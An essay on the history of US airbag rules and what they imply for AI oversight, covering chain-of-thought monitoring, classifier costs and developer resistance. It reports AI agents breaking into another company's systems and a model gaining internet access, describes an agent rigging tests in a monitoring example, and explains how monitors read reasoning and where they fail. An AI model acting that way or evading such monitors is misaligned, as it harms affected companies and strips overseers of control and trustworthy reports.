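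By then almost all manufacturers planned to comply with automatic belts, so the independent study supported the insurers' case for keeping the 1977 rule, but not a case for preferring airbags at 1981 prices. The study is less useful for judging what airbags would have been worth once mass production had lowered their price.

The insurers' interest in preventing injuries mostly matched the public's. An insurer saves money when someone avoids a serious injury, and that person benefits far more. The insurers also published research showing that belt advertising had weak effects and belt laws had stronger ones, even though these findings were at times inconvenient for their own campaign.

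The insurers' interests differed from the public's in a few cases. After two tests with cadavers in 1977 suggested that airbags might cause injuries, Haddon told Congress that the bodies might have had earlier medical conditions. He may have been right, but he was quicker to explain away bad results than a neutral researcher should have been. Insurers and their allies also helped to weaken state belt laws in the 1980s to preserve the federal passive restraint rule. That probably caused some deaths in the short run, but they expected the rule to prevent more.

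### How much either pressure mattered

Lawsuits came too late to explain why companies adopted airbags. They gave manufacturers a reason for caution from 1969, but the Supreme Court decided whether people could sue over missing airbags only after every new car had them. Mashaw and Harfst suggest that liability and market pressure might have spread some safety devices without federal rules, but they mean later devices that companies were already installing.

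Insurers acted early enough, but the discount Allstate was offering in 1973 was too weak to create a market. Their money and persistence had more effect on the government. They challenged the 1981 withdrawal in the case that led to the 1983 ruling, and went back to court when Dole's rule included a way to cancel the requirement. Others also challenged the withdrawal, so the first case might have been brought without insurers. But few others had as much to spend on a dispute that had already lasted more than a decade, or as clear a financial reason to continue.

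## What airbags did on the road

Frontal airbags have saved tens of thousands of lives in the United States, but each year they have saved only about a third to a half as many as NHTSA forecast in the 1970s. They also killed more than 290 people, mostly children, in minor crashes that the victims should have survived.

William Coleman's forecast in December 1976, that a passive restraint rule could prevent 12,000 deaths a year, was among the most optimistic. Charles Kahane was the NHTSA statistician who argued in the 1970s that the agency was overestimating airbags. His *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015) puts NHTSA's forecast for airbags at 9,000 a year in both 1974 and 1977. The agency's higher 1974 figure of 11,600 was for airbags combined with lap belts. Road deaths fell between the two forecasts, after the energy crisis and the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, but NHTSA also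 raised its estimate of how well airbags worked, so the forecast stayed the same.

| Forecast or result | Reduction in risk of death | Lives saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 forecast | 32 percent | 9,000 |
| 1977 forecast | 40 percent | 9,000 |
| 1984 forecast, cautious version | 20 percent | 4,570 |
| Results | 12 percent for drivers, 14 percent for front passengers aged 13 or older | 2,790 in 2017; 4,330 in 2019 |

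The 2017 figure comes from NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2017 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2019), which credits seat belts with saving 14,955 lives that year. The 2019 figure comes from a newer NHTSA study, cited in Mueller's *Airbags* page for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which puts the total saved by airbags through 2019 at 70,059. Airbags cannot have become 50 percent more useful in two years, so most of the gap must come from differences in method.

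NHTSA calculates these totals from the number of people who died, the restraints they used and the effectiveness of those restraints, rather than by examining each crash (Glassbrenner 2003). If airbags reduce the risk of death by a share *e*, and *D* people died in seats with airbags, then *D*/(1 − *e*) would have died without them. The airbags therefore saved *D* × *e*/(1 − *e*) people. At 12 percent effectiveness, that is 12 lives saved for every 88 deaths.

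### How NHTSA measured the effect

Kahane relies on a 2001 NHTSA study that compared two people in the same car, and then two kinds of crash. Comparing death rates in cars with and without airbags would be misleading, because cars with airbags were newer and differed in other ways.

For several years, many models had an airbag only for the driver. The study looked at crashes that killed the driver, the front passenger or both. In cars without airbags, 22,535 drivers and 24,168 passengers died, or 0.93 drivers for every passenger. In cars with only a driver's airbag, 3,654 drivers and 4,420 passengers died, or 0.83 drivers for every passenger. The driver's risk relative to the passenger's was 11 percent lower in these cars. Most other improvements to the car would have protected both people, so they would not have changed the ratio much.

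The other comparison used driver deaths in side impacts, rear impacts and rollovers as a baseline, because frontal airbags do little in those crashes. When models gained airbags, the ratio of frontal to other driver deaths fell from 1.90 to 1.51, a 20 percent reduction in frontal deaths. About 65 percent of the deaths were frontal, so driver deaths fell 13 percent overall. NHTSA averaged the two results to get 12 percent, and its three earlier studies had found 11 or 12 percent.

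The first method covers only cars carrying a front passenger. The second would overstate the benefit of airbags if something else made frontal crashes safer at the same time, as rising belt use may have done slightly. But the two methods could go wrong for different reasons, so their near agreement is reassuring.

The study also had enough data to separate drivers by belt use:

| Occupant | Fewer deaths in all crashes | Fewer deaths in head-on impacts |
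|---|---|---|
| Unbelted driver | 14 percent | 34 percent |
| Belted driver | 11 percent | 21 percent |
| Front passenger aged 13 or older | 14 percent | 32 percent |

Lap and shoulder belts alone reduce a driver's risk of death by 45 percent. An airbag reduces a belted driver's remaining risk by another 11 percent, leaving 49 percent (0.55 × 0.89) of the risk of an unbelted driver without an airbag. The total reduction is therefore 51 percent.

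The evidence on injuries is weaker. One NHTSA report to Congress estimated that belts alone reduced serious injuries by 69 percent and belts with airbags by 67 percent, which would mean airbags harmed people who wore belts. Kahane considers both figures implausibly high, partly because uninjured people tend to say they were wearing a belt when they were not. By comparing only people who were hurt, he found that airbags reduced serious injuries by 21 percent for unbelted occupants and 12 percent for belted ones.

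### Why the forecasts were too high

Rising belt use explains part of the shortfall. Of every 100 unbelted people who would die without an airbag, airbags save 14. If all 100 had worn belts, the belts would have saved 45, and airbags would have saved 11 percent of the other 55, or about 6 people. Airbags in every car would therefore prevent about 13 of every 100 such deaths at the 1984 belt use rate of 14 percent, but about 7 at the 2012 rate of 86 percent.

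This calculation probably exaggerates the effect of belt use, because people who don't wear belts are also more likely to crash. Even so, belt use explains a drop only from 13 to 7, while NHTSA had forecast 40 in 1977. Most of the agency's error came from overestimating how well airbags would protect people who wore no belt.

In the 1970s NHTSA knew that airbags protected dummies when a car hit a barrier head-on at 35 miles an hour. It therefore assumed that airbags would prevent essentially all deaths in frontal crashes up to that severity, regardless of how people had died. But many of them had hit the side of the car, been thrown out, or died in a passenger compartment that collapsed.

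In 1984 two NHTSA analysts, apparently including Kahane, independently reviewed about 800 deaths of unbelted people in front seats. They concluded that an airbag would probably not have helped in 72 to 77 percent of the cases, so airbags could prevent at most 23 to 28 percent of such deaths. NHTSA then lowered its most cautious forecast to 20 percent. The reviewers needed only files on ordinary crashes, so the agency could have learned much of this before many cars had airbags.

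In 1973, General Motors estimated that an airbag alone would prevent 18 percent of deaths, which was much closer to the later measurements than NHTSA's forecasts were. Its engineers estimated that lap and shoulder belts would prevent 31 percent. That was too low, so their argument that belts protected people better than airbags was stronger than they realized.

More driving offset some of the shortfall. In a shorter paper, Kahane notes that airbags' effectiveness has stayed quite stable, while the number of lives they save each year changes with how many vehicles have them and how far people drive. The results also include light trucks, which the 1977 rule did not cover.

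### The people airbags killed

Because an airbag has to fill very quickly, the gas pressure is much higher at the start than when the bag is full. Early bags often came out at 200 miles an hour or more. Someone sitting well back hits the bag once it is full, but someone within about four inches of it takes the force of the bag as it opens.

Infants in rear-facing seats in the front of the car are always that close to the airbag. Unbelted children slide forward when the driver brakes before a crash, and short drivers often sit close to the wheel. General Motors had warned of the danger to children in 1969.

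By late 1995 NHTSA had identified 30 deaths from airbags in crashes that people should have survived. By January 2009 it had confirmed the deaths of 29 infants in rear-facing seats, 162 other children and 92 adult drivers, of whom 31 were at least 70 years old. According to Mueller, more than 80 percent of the people killed were unbelted or improperly restrained.

These counts include only deaths reported to NHTSA and do not subtract children whom airbags saved. Kahane avoided both problems with a statistical analysis and found that front passengers aged 12 or younger were 22 percent more likely to die with a first-generation airbag than without one. In head-on impacts, the bags multiplied the risk by about five and a half for infants in rear-facing seats and roughly doubled it for unbelted children up to age 5. For belted children aged 6 to 10, there was no clear effect in either direction.

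By these estimates, first-generation airbags killed 172 more children than they saved from 1993 to 2008. Investigators confirmed 171 child deaths from airbags, so it seems that either the airbags saved few children or investigators missed about as many deaths as the airbags prevented.

### The unbelted dummy and the redesign

Standard 208 encouraged manufacturers to make powerful airbags. It required a crash test into a barrier at 30 miles an hour with unbelted dummies the size of an average man. Stopping an unbelted body that heavy takes a lot of gas, delivered quickly. Testing with unbelted dummies made sense in the early 1980s, when fewer than one person in five wore a belt. By the mid-1990s most people wore belts, but manufacturers still had to pass the test.

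In March 1997 NHTSA let automakers use a sled test with a gentler deceleration instead. Suppliers made most of the new airbags less powerful simply by removing some propellant. Peak pressure fell by an average of 13 percent, and pressure built up about a fifth more slowly. About 70 percent of new vehicles were certified with the sled test for the whole 1998 model year, and 99 percent were by 1999.

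| Type of airbag | Test with an unbelted adult dummy | Confirmed child deaths by January 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| First generation, mostly before 1998 | Barrier at 30 miles an hour | 171 |
| Less powerful, from 1998 | Gentler sled test | 20 |
| Advanced, phased in from 2003 to 2006 | Barrier at 20 to 25 miles an hour | None |

From 1998 to 2003, when both the older and the redesigned airbags were in use, the older ones killed about 350 children per billion vehicle-years and the redesigned ones killed 62. These rates are a fairer comparison than the totals because the older bags had been on the road longer. Kahane estimates that the redesign saved 189 children.

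The extra force that killed children seems to have given adults little or no additional protection. The ratio of frontal to other driver deaths was 1.293 with the older airbags and 1.291 with the less powerful ones. Unbelted drivers did about 5 percent worse with the less powerful airbags. This difference was not statistically significant, but the extra force may still have given them a small benefit.

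Families could also put children in the back seat. Albaum writes that car makers, insurers and safety groups worked together to promote this and seat belt use. From June 1995, NHTSA allowed a manual switch for the passenger airbag in pickup trucks without a suitable rear seat.

Somebody had to remember to use the switch, which was the kind of problem passive protection was meant to solve. A survey of 3,182 pickups in 2000 found the airbag switched on for 26 percent of front passengers aged 1 to 6 and 70 percent of those aged 11 or 12. It was switched off for 15 percent of adults aged 20 to 59. Kahane estimates that by 2012 drivers had saved 22 children by switching airbags off, while 114 adults had died because their airbags were off. On those numbers alone, the switch did more harm than good. But manufacturers might not have put passenger airbags in pickups without the switch, and those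 airbags saved 453 adults.

In May 2000 NHTSA required advanced airbags, which manufacturers phased in between September 2003 and September 2006. Most use a weight sensor in the seat to turn off the passenger airbag when a child is sitting there. Others inflate gently when the passenger is small. NHTSA also added a crash test with a belted dummy the size of a small woman.

The lack of confirmed child deaths with advanced airbags is encouraging, but people may have stopped reporting such cases as they became rare. Among all child front passengers in frontal crashes from 2004 to 2011, the death rate was 207 per billion vehicle-years with advanced airbags and 218 with the earlier, less powerful ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 1997 change and moving children to the back seat had probably already removed most of the danger.

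A different defect led to the largest vehicle recall in American history. Inflators from the Japanese supplier Takata could rupture and throw metal fragments at occupants. Mueller reports that by 2022 manufacturers had recalled an estimated 67 million vehicles, 6 million of which still needed repairs, and that the defect had caused at least 23 confirmed deaths and more than 250 reported injuries in the United States. Airbags save far more people every year than the defect is known to have killed, but the Takata case shows how widely a hidden fault can spread when many manufacturers buy the same part.

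### What each life saved cost

Airbags cost more per life saved than officials had promised. Once every car on the road has airbags, the yearly cost is the cost of equipping that year's new cars. In 1977 the government estimated that airbags would add $112 to the cost of each car. With 11 million new cars and 9,000 lives saved a year, that is about $137,000 per life saved, or $580,000 in 2019 dollars.

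The 1984 estimate of $320 a car, or about $790 in 2019 dollars, is a reasonable starting point for the actual cost. With about 17 million new vehicles a year, that comes to $3.1 million per life saved if airbags save 4,330 people a year and $4.8 million if they save 2,790. These figures are five to eight times the 1977 forecast. They may be too high, because the $320 was a forecast and airbags became much cheaper with mass production. They also exclude the value of preventing injuries.

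A driver's airbag costs less per life saved than a passenger's because the driver's seat is always occupied. If the two bags cost the same and an adult or teenager sits in the passenger seat on a quarter of trips, the driver's airbag costs about $2 million to $3 million per life saved and the passenger's about $7 million to $11 million. If each survivor lives another 40 years, that is $50,000 to $80,000 per life-year for the driver's airbag and $170,000 to $270,000 for the passenger's.

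Federal safety standards as a whole have been cheaper per death prevented. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) estimates that they cost just over $1 trillion from 1968 to 2019 and produced $17.3 trillion in benefits. According to NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, they prevented more than 860,000 deaths in that period. For each death prevented, the cost was about $1.2 million and the benefit, including injuries and damage avoided, was about $20 million. NHTSA is judging its own rules here, but by these figures even the passenger airbag would probably pass a cost-benefit test.

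### What the delay cost in lives

The harm done by the delay depends on what would have happened otherwise. One possibility is that NHTSA would have required front airbags in every new car from the 1984 model year, the final deadline in the 1977 rule. Manufacturers actually took until about 1995 to put them in every new car. Because they introduced airbags gradually, the delay left the equivalent of roughly nine model years of cars without them.

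NHTSA's 1977 forecast that airbags would save 9,000 lives a year at 40 percent effectiveness implies about 22,500 annual deaths among people airbags might protect. If half of those people would have worn belts during the life of the cars, airbags would have prevented about 10 percent of the deaths, or 2,250 a year. Each model year without airbags eventually leads to about as many additional deaths as a fully equipped fleet prevents in one year, so nine model years would have led to about 20,000. Starting with the 1976 model year, as the 1972 rule required, would have added eight model years of airbags and saved roughly another 18,000 lives, but airbags were much less ready then.

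These estimates assume that early airbags would have worked as well as later ones, and that people would have driven and worn seat belts as they actually did. They also leave out light trucks.

The 1981 rescission by itself probably caused far fewer deaths, because manufacturers were planning to meet the 1977 rule almost entirely with automatic belts. They eventually sold 31 million cars with such belts. In 1987 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked 253 parked cars with automatic lap and shoulder belts and found more than 99 percent of the belts unbuckled, so drivers were using them like manual belts. In 1991 the usage rate for these belts was 64 percent, compared with 56 percent for manual belts in cars of similar age. By 1994 the two rates were equal. NHTSA's 1981 guess that detachable belts would raise use by zero to 10 percentage points was about right, although state belt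 laws had narrowed the gap by the time these rates were measured.

Use of motorised shoulder belts was much higher at first, above 90 percent in 1991. But many people left the separate lap belt undone, and automatic shoulder belts reduced deaths by only 32 percent, compared with 45 percent for ordinary lap and shoulder belts. Saving close to 20,000 people would have required an airbag rule, the option NHTSA failed to consider in 1981.

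The best argument for the delay is that earlier airbags would have killed more children. Far more children rode unbelted in the early 1980s, and few parents knew that the front seat was dangerous. At the rate recorded from 1998 to 2003, first-generation airbags in 100 million cars would kill about 35 children a year. Even at ten times that rate in the 1980s, they would have killed 350 a year, far fewer than the 2,250 people they would have saved.

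But the public might not have accepted that tradeoff. Congress banned the ignition interlock in 1974 largely because it annoyed drivers, and the deaths of hundreds of children would have been a much stronger reason to ban airbags. A ban could have caused more deaths than the delay did.

The danger was avoidable even with an early start, though. General Motors' engineers had worked on gentler passenger airbags by 1972, and the 1997 redesign relied mostly on less propellant. NHTSA could also have required driver's airbags first. Assuming the passenger seat is occupied on a quarter of trips, these would have saved about 15,000 of the 20,000 lives while avoiding nearly all the child deaths.

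## What AI oversight costs and what pushes developers to adopt it

Airbags mainly added a cost to each car. Checking the work of an AI system can use computing power and experts' time, delay the system's release and make it less capable. Developers have measured the computing power fairly well for one kind of check, but public figures for the rest are rough or missing.

### A weaker model reads a stronger one's reasoning

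Many recent AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second model reads that text for signs of misbehaviour. This is a scalable oversight method because the second model can be weaker than the one it checks.

Suppose a company asks an AI agent (a model that can run commands and use other tools) to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests. Monitoring could work like this:

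1. During training, the developer rewards the agent for good results and neither rewards nor punishes what it writes in its chain of thought. The agent then has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look innocent.
2. While the agent works, the system records its reasoning, its commands and its final answer.
3. A smaller model that the developer trusts, the monitor, reads the record and answers a set question, such as whether the agent tried to pass the tests without repairing the program.
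4. If the monitor is suspicious enough, the system stops the agent or sends the record to a stronger model or a person.
5. The reviewer can ask the agent follow-up questions, and the monitor reads the reasoning behind those answers too.

Even a fairly weak monitor that couldn't repair the program can see the problem if the agent has written that it cannot find the fault and will rig the tests. A monitor that saw only the finished code would have to understand the program well enough to notice that the tests were rigged.

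OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations of how well a monitor can understand a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. In some, researchers changed part of the task and checked whether the monitor could tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour had changed. In others, experts listed the few ways to solve a problem, and the monitor had to identify the steps the model had taken. A monitor's score is the share of real cases it catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90 percent and clears 95 percent scores about 0.86, while one that flags everything scores zero.

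In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. They also improved when they had more computing power to think with, and improved faster if they could see the reasoning. The gain from more computing power is encouraging for scalable oversight because it suggests a developer could partly make up for a weak monitor by letting it think longer. But monitors did very badly on one test of whether a model's reasoning revealed that it was flattering the user.

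The method also depends on conditions the developer may not control. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold. Three are that the model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, people must be able to read that reasoning, and they must learn more from reading it than from watching the model's actions.

An independent monitor usually needs the developer's cooperation to run this check. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic has a setting that returns the full text. Google shows the full reasoning in one of its own tools but does not send it to customers' software.

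### Computing power

The computation a model needs per word is roughly proportional to its size. A monitor one-tenth the size of the agent would therefore add about 10 percent to the computation if it read everything once, plus whatever it needed for its own reasoning. OpenAI monitors all tool use by outside customers of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this monitoring has a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure.

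The best cost figures are for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are models that screen users' requests and its Claude models' answers for dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. They mainly guard against people misusing the model rather than misbehaviour by the model itself, so the figures are only a rough guide to the cost of chain-of-thought monitoring.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of these classifiers blocked 95 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have got past Claude's safety training. It also added 23.7 percent to computing costs and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38 percent of harmless requests. A more accurate classifier that read both sides of the conversation needed 50 percent more computing.

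Anthropic then split the check into two stages. The first stage, a probe, is a small calculation on numbers the model has already produced while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. The probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, an explainer from the United Nations University, reports that the probe flags about 5.5 percent of exchanges and that the final decision gives the probe slightly more weight than the classifier.

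If the probe uses *p* compute per exchange, the classifier uses *c* and the probe flags a share *f* of exchanges, the average compute per exchange is *p* + *fc*. *c* is about 36 percent of the model's own compute, which is 50 percent more than the first version's 23.7 percent. Running that classifier on 5.5 percent of exchanges would add about 2 percent. Anthropic puts the whole system at roughly 1 percent, presumably because the second-stage classifier is also smaller. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) reports a 40-fold saving over the single large classifier, which fits these numbers.

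The new system also refuses only about one harmless request in 2,000. These are Anthropic's own measurements, but they come partly from a month of real traffic. A developer's first estimate of a check's burden may therefore be far too high a year later, at least when engineers have a commercial reason to reduce that burden.

### Experts' time

A monitor saves people from reading everything an AI agent does, but they still have to deal with its mistakes. When misbehaviour is rare, even a small error rate can create a lot of work. As an invented example, suppose an agent does a million tasks and misbehaves in 100 of them. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the bad cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would raise about 10,090 alarms, all but 90 of them false. At five minutes each, people would spend about 840 hours checking them. A second monitor that removed 95 percent of the false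 alarms without missing any real ones would cut this to about 50 hours.

Testing takes skilled people too. Anthropic's testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new classifiers, which is about ten months of full-time work for one person. Some assessments go well beyond attacking a finished product. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an arrangement for six people from Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, to work inside OpenAI for four months. That is two years of work for one person, not counting the time of the OpenAI staff who have to help them.

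Nobody seems to have published the full cost of such an assessment. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the nonprofit, which evaluates advanced AI models, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies supply access and computing. METR's donors therefore bear part of the cost. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, but that money covers much more than evaluation.

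### Lost ability and lost time

A developer may also have to give up some performance to keep a model's reasoning readable, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Its researchers found that a small model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor because it writes out more of its reasoning.

The computing power a model uses is roughly its size multiplied by the amount it writes. If a model a quarter of the size had to write eight times as much to do equally well, it would use twice the computing power, and users might wait longer for an answer. The developer could instead keep computing power the same and accept a slightly less capable system. OpenAI gives no single percentage for the tax. It trained each model in the comparison only once and measured ability on maths, science and coding, so the trade-off could differ elsewhere.

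In December 2025 OpenAI also reported that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, did not seem to make reasoning much harder to monitor at the scale it then used. Nine months later, its new Astra model was harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's own safety document, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it was better behaved than its predecessor, and added more monitoring.

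This may mean that OpenAI was unwilling to accept the tax, or that it had no equally capable and more readable model to release. The company has not published what such a model would have cost. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out that OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, had co-written a 2025 paper warning that this kind of monitoring was valuable but fragile.

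OpenAI has been more willing to lose time. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring, and held back a larger training run until August 28. The company also delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

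OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1. OpenAI has not said how much either pause cost. The monitors also burden customers by sometimes slowing or stopping legitimate work.

### How much do developers resist?

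Kroll, Smart and colleagues argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that incentives inside organisations favour adding capabilities to a system over safety work, which people often see as adding cost and delay. AI developers have these incentives, but their conduct in 2026 was more mixed than the argument suggests.

OpenAI calls keeping chains of thought monitorable a "core goal" of its research. It has published many of its tests for this and retroactively added results to its safety reports on several older models. Although no law required them to, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning early in 2026, before the summer's incidents, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes.

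The pauses are weaker evidence of goodwill, because a company whose agents have just broken into another company has a strong reason to improve its controls, whatever it thinks of oversight in general. They show that a developer will accept weeks of delay after a public failure, but they are little evidence of whether it would do so before one.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. But in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. These decisions conflict less than they seem to, because a company that pauses alone could lose its place in the market, while it gives up comparatively little by letting in a few evaluators.

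Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR now has access similar to an employee's and will publish its results. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees can see almost everything except user data, legal material and details of how the models are built. It adds that Anthropic cannot block publication but can ask METR to remove information in a few categories agreed beforehand.

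Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is less independent. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to match Anthropic. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. That seems right, at least for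 the first phase, because each assessor gets the access OpenAI agrees it needs for a particular assessment.

In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whatever the reason, evaluators who rely on talking to staff will learn less if staff are afraid to talk.

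Outsiders have already found problems that OpenAI's own checks missed. In October, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, though the two groups had not verified the fixes.

Developers have so far accepted oversight when it took computing power or a few weeks and they could set most of the terms. They have been more reluctant to make binding promises to stop or to give outsiders full access. It is less clear whether they would adopt a method that made their best model noticeably worse than a competitor's.

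### Accords and laws

The White House accord of September 2026 is fairly demanding but not binding. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it. They pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether they follow human intentions, and to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. A company that ignored the accord would risk embarrassment, and perhaps stricter rules later.

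The table compares the accord with the main laws as they stood in December 2026.

| Measure | What it asks of developers | Oversight of the model, or disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Monitor their systems and work with an outside evaluator | Oversight, but voluntary |
| California's 2025 law on advanced AI | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | Mainly disclosure |
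| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols; report serious incidents | Mainly disclosure |
| Illinois's audit law | Undergo audits, starting in 2028 | Checks on the developer |
| European Union's AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Test the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Oversight |
| European Union's AI Act, for high-risk uses | Design systems so that people can oversee them | Oversight, but postponed |

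California's emphasis on disclosure was deliberate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with more public information, protection for whistleblowers and third-party assessments. It also recommended a system for reporting harm after a model's release.

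The California law that followed goes slightly beyond disclosure, because the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. But the developer writes the framework and can remove a promise that becomes inconvenient, much as Anthropic removed its pledge to pause.

Illinois's audits could be stricter, depending on what auditors can see and how good their methods are. Researchers told NPR that evaluations often fail to predict how an AI system will behave outside the test. An audit can still establish whether a company runs the monitors it claims to, which is easier than predicting a system's behavior.

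The European Union has the strongest powers. It can fine developers of general-purpose models and demand information from them, and it requires developers of the most capable models to test for serious risks. The AI Act does not prescribe a particular method, so a developer could comply without reading chains of thought. The duty closest to AI oversight is that a person must be able to understand and override a system's output in high-risk uses such as hiring, but the European Union has postponed this duty along with others.

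Disclosure rules can still encourage oversight. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes an indicator for each of its five conditions, so that outsiders could see which condition was failing. If developers had to publish these indicators for every new model, customers and regulators could notice a decline like Astra's early and compare companies, but they would still have no power to stop a release.

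### Injury suits and insurance

Lawsuits can make harm expensive for a developer without specifying which checks to use. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let much of a lawsuit proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. They also alleged that OpenAI's own systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm.

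If a court accepts that kind of evidence, a monitor could increase a developer's legal risk when nobody acts on its warnings, and a cautious lawyer might prefer fewer records. But plaintiffs could also argue that a developer with no monitor should have had one, so the legal risk could either discourage or encourage oversight. Both suits concern harm to people talking to a chatbot, so they are a poor guide to how a court would treat a case in which an agent attacks another company's computers.

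Insurers have begun to limit their coverage of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, produced optional clauses that let them exclude injuries and losses connected with generative AI from general liability policies starting in January 2026. These exclusions don't require companies to oversee their AI, but a company that has to pay for its own accidents has more reason to prevent them.

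Insurers can require more in a policy written specifically for AI. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer cover, developed by the start-up Armilla, for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. An insurer has to test a tool to know how well it should perform, so this kind of policy encourages measurement. But the cover is mainly for businesses that use AI, and the loss from one ordinary tool is much easier to price than the damage an advanced agent might do.

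## What the airbag delay implies for AI oversight

John Hetrick applied for his airbag patent 46 years before the last federal deadline. Only some of those years resemble a case in which a safety measure works but the companies that would have to use it object.

| Years | Length | What held airbags back | What could hold back an AI oversight method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 1969 | 17 years | Nobody had a workable bag until the end of the period, or had proposed a rule | Nobody has a method that works well enough |
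| 1969 to 1984 | 15 years | Companies, courts, presidents and Congress kept getting the rule changed | Developers object to the cost or the lost performance |
| 1984 to 1998 | 14 years | Manufacturers had to redesign their cars, and the rules gave them time | Engineers have to add the method to every product |

### Which years to compare

The fifteen years of dispute are the part of the airbag's history most like a case in which AI developers resist an oversight method that works. The match isn't exact, because airbags still had serious faults in 1969, including the danger to children. General Motors first sold airbags to the public in the 1974 model year, and the dispute continued for about ten years after that, over a device that mostly worked. An AI developer who says a new method isn't ready may likewise be right for the first few years.

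The fourteen years of phase-in would probably shrink the most. Car makers had to redesign dashboards and steering wheels, order tools and wait for suppliers to expand. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a monitor for every customer in a software update. (One that publishes its model for others to run cannot.)

Hearings, lawsuits and elections take about as long for software as for cars, so a dispute over AI rules might not be much shorter. But some of the fifteen years were lead time, which could be shorter for software. Brock Adams's 1977 rule gave manufacturers more than four years to begin complying, and a new president took office before that deadline. With a six-month deadline, the rule would have taken effect almost three years before the 1980 election.

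### Fifteen years of AI progress

A dispute that began in late 2026 and lasted as long as the one over airbags would end in 2041. Forecasts made in 2026 differ widely on what AI systems will be able to do by then. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected AI to outperform even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming that it does so this century (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026).

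The dispute would end thirteen years after AI systems began doing research on their own if OpenAI's schedule is right, but nine years before AI reached that level if the slower forecast is. OpenAI's date is a target, and the company has reasons to sound ambitious. But the slower forecast is for a very high level of capability, and systems well below it already need oversight, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

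Bommasani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the history of seat belts in their report for California. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, the federal government required belts in new cars from 1968, and a 1984 poll still found 65 percent of Americans opposed to laws requiring people to wear them. They write that a debate lasting decades may have been acceptable for seat belts, but that society has only a fraction of that time for AI. Airbags would have made their point more strongly, because they took twenty-nine years to get from a proposed rule to the final deadline, while the belt requirement came nine years after Volvo's design.

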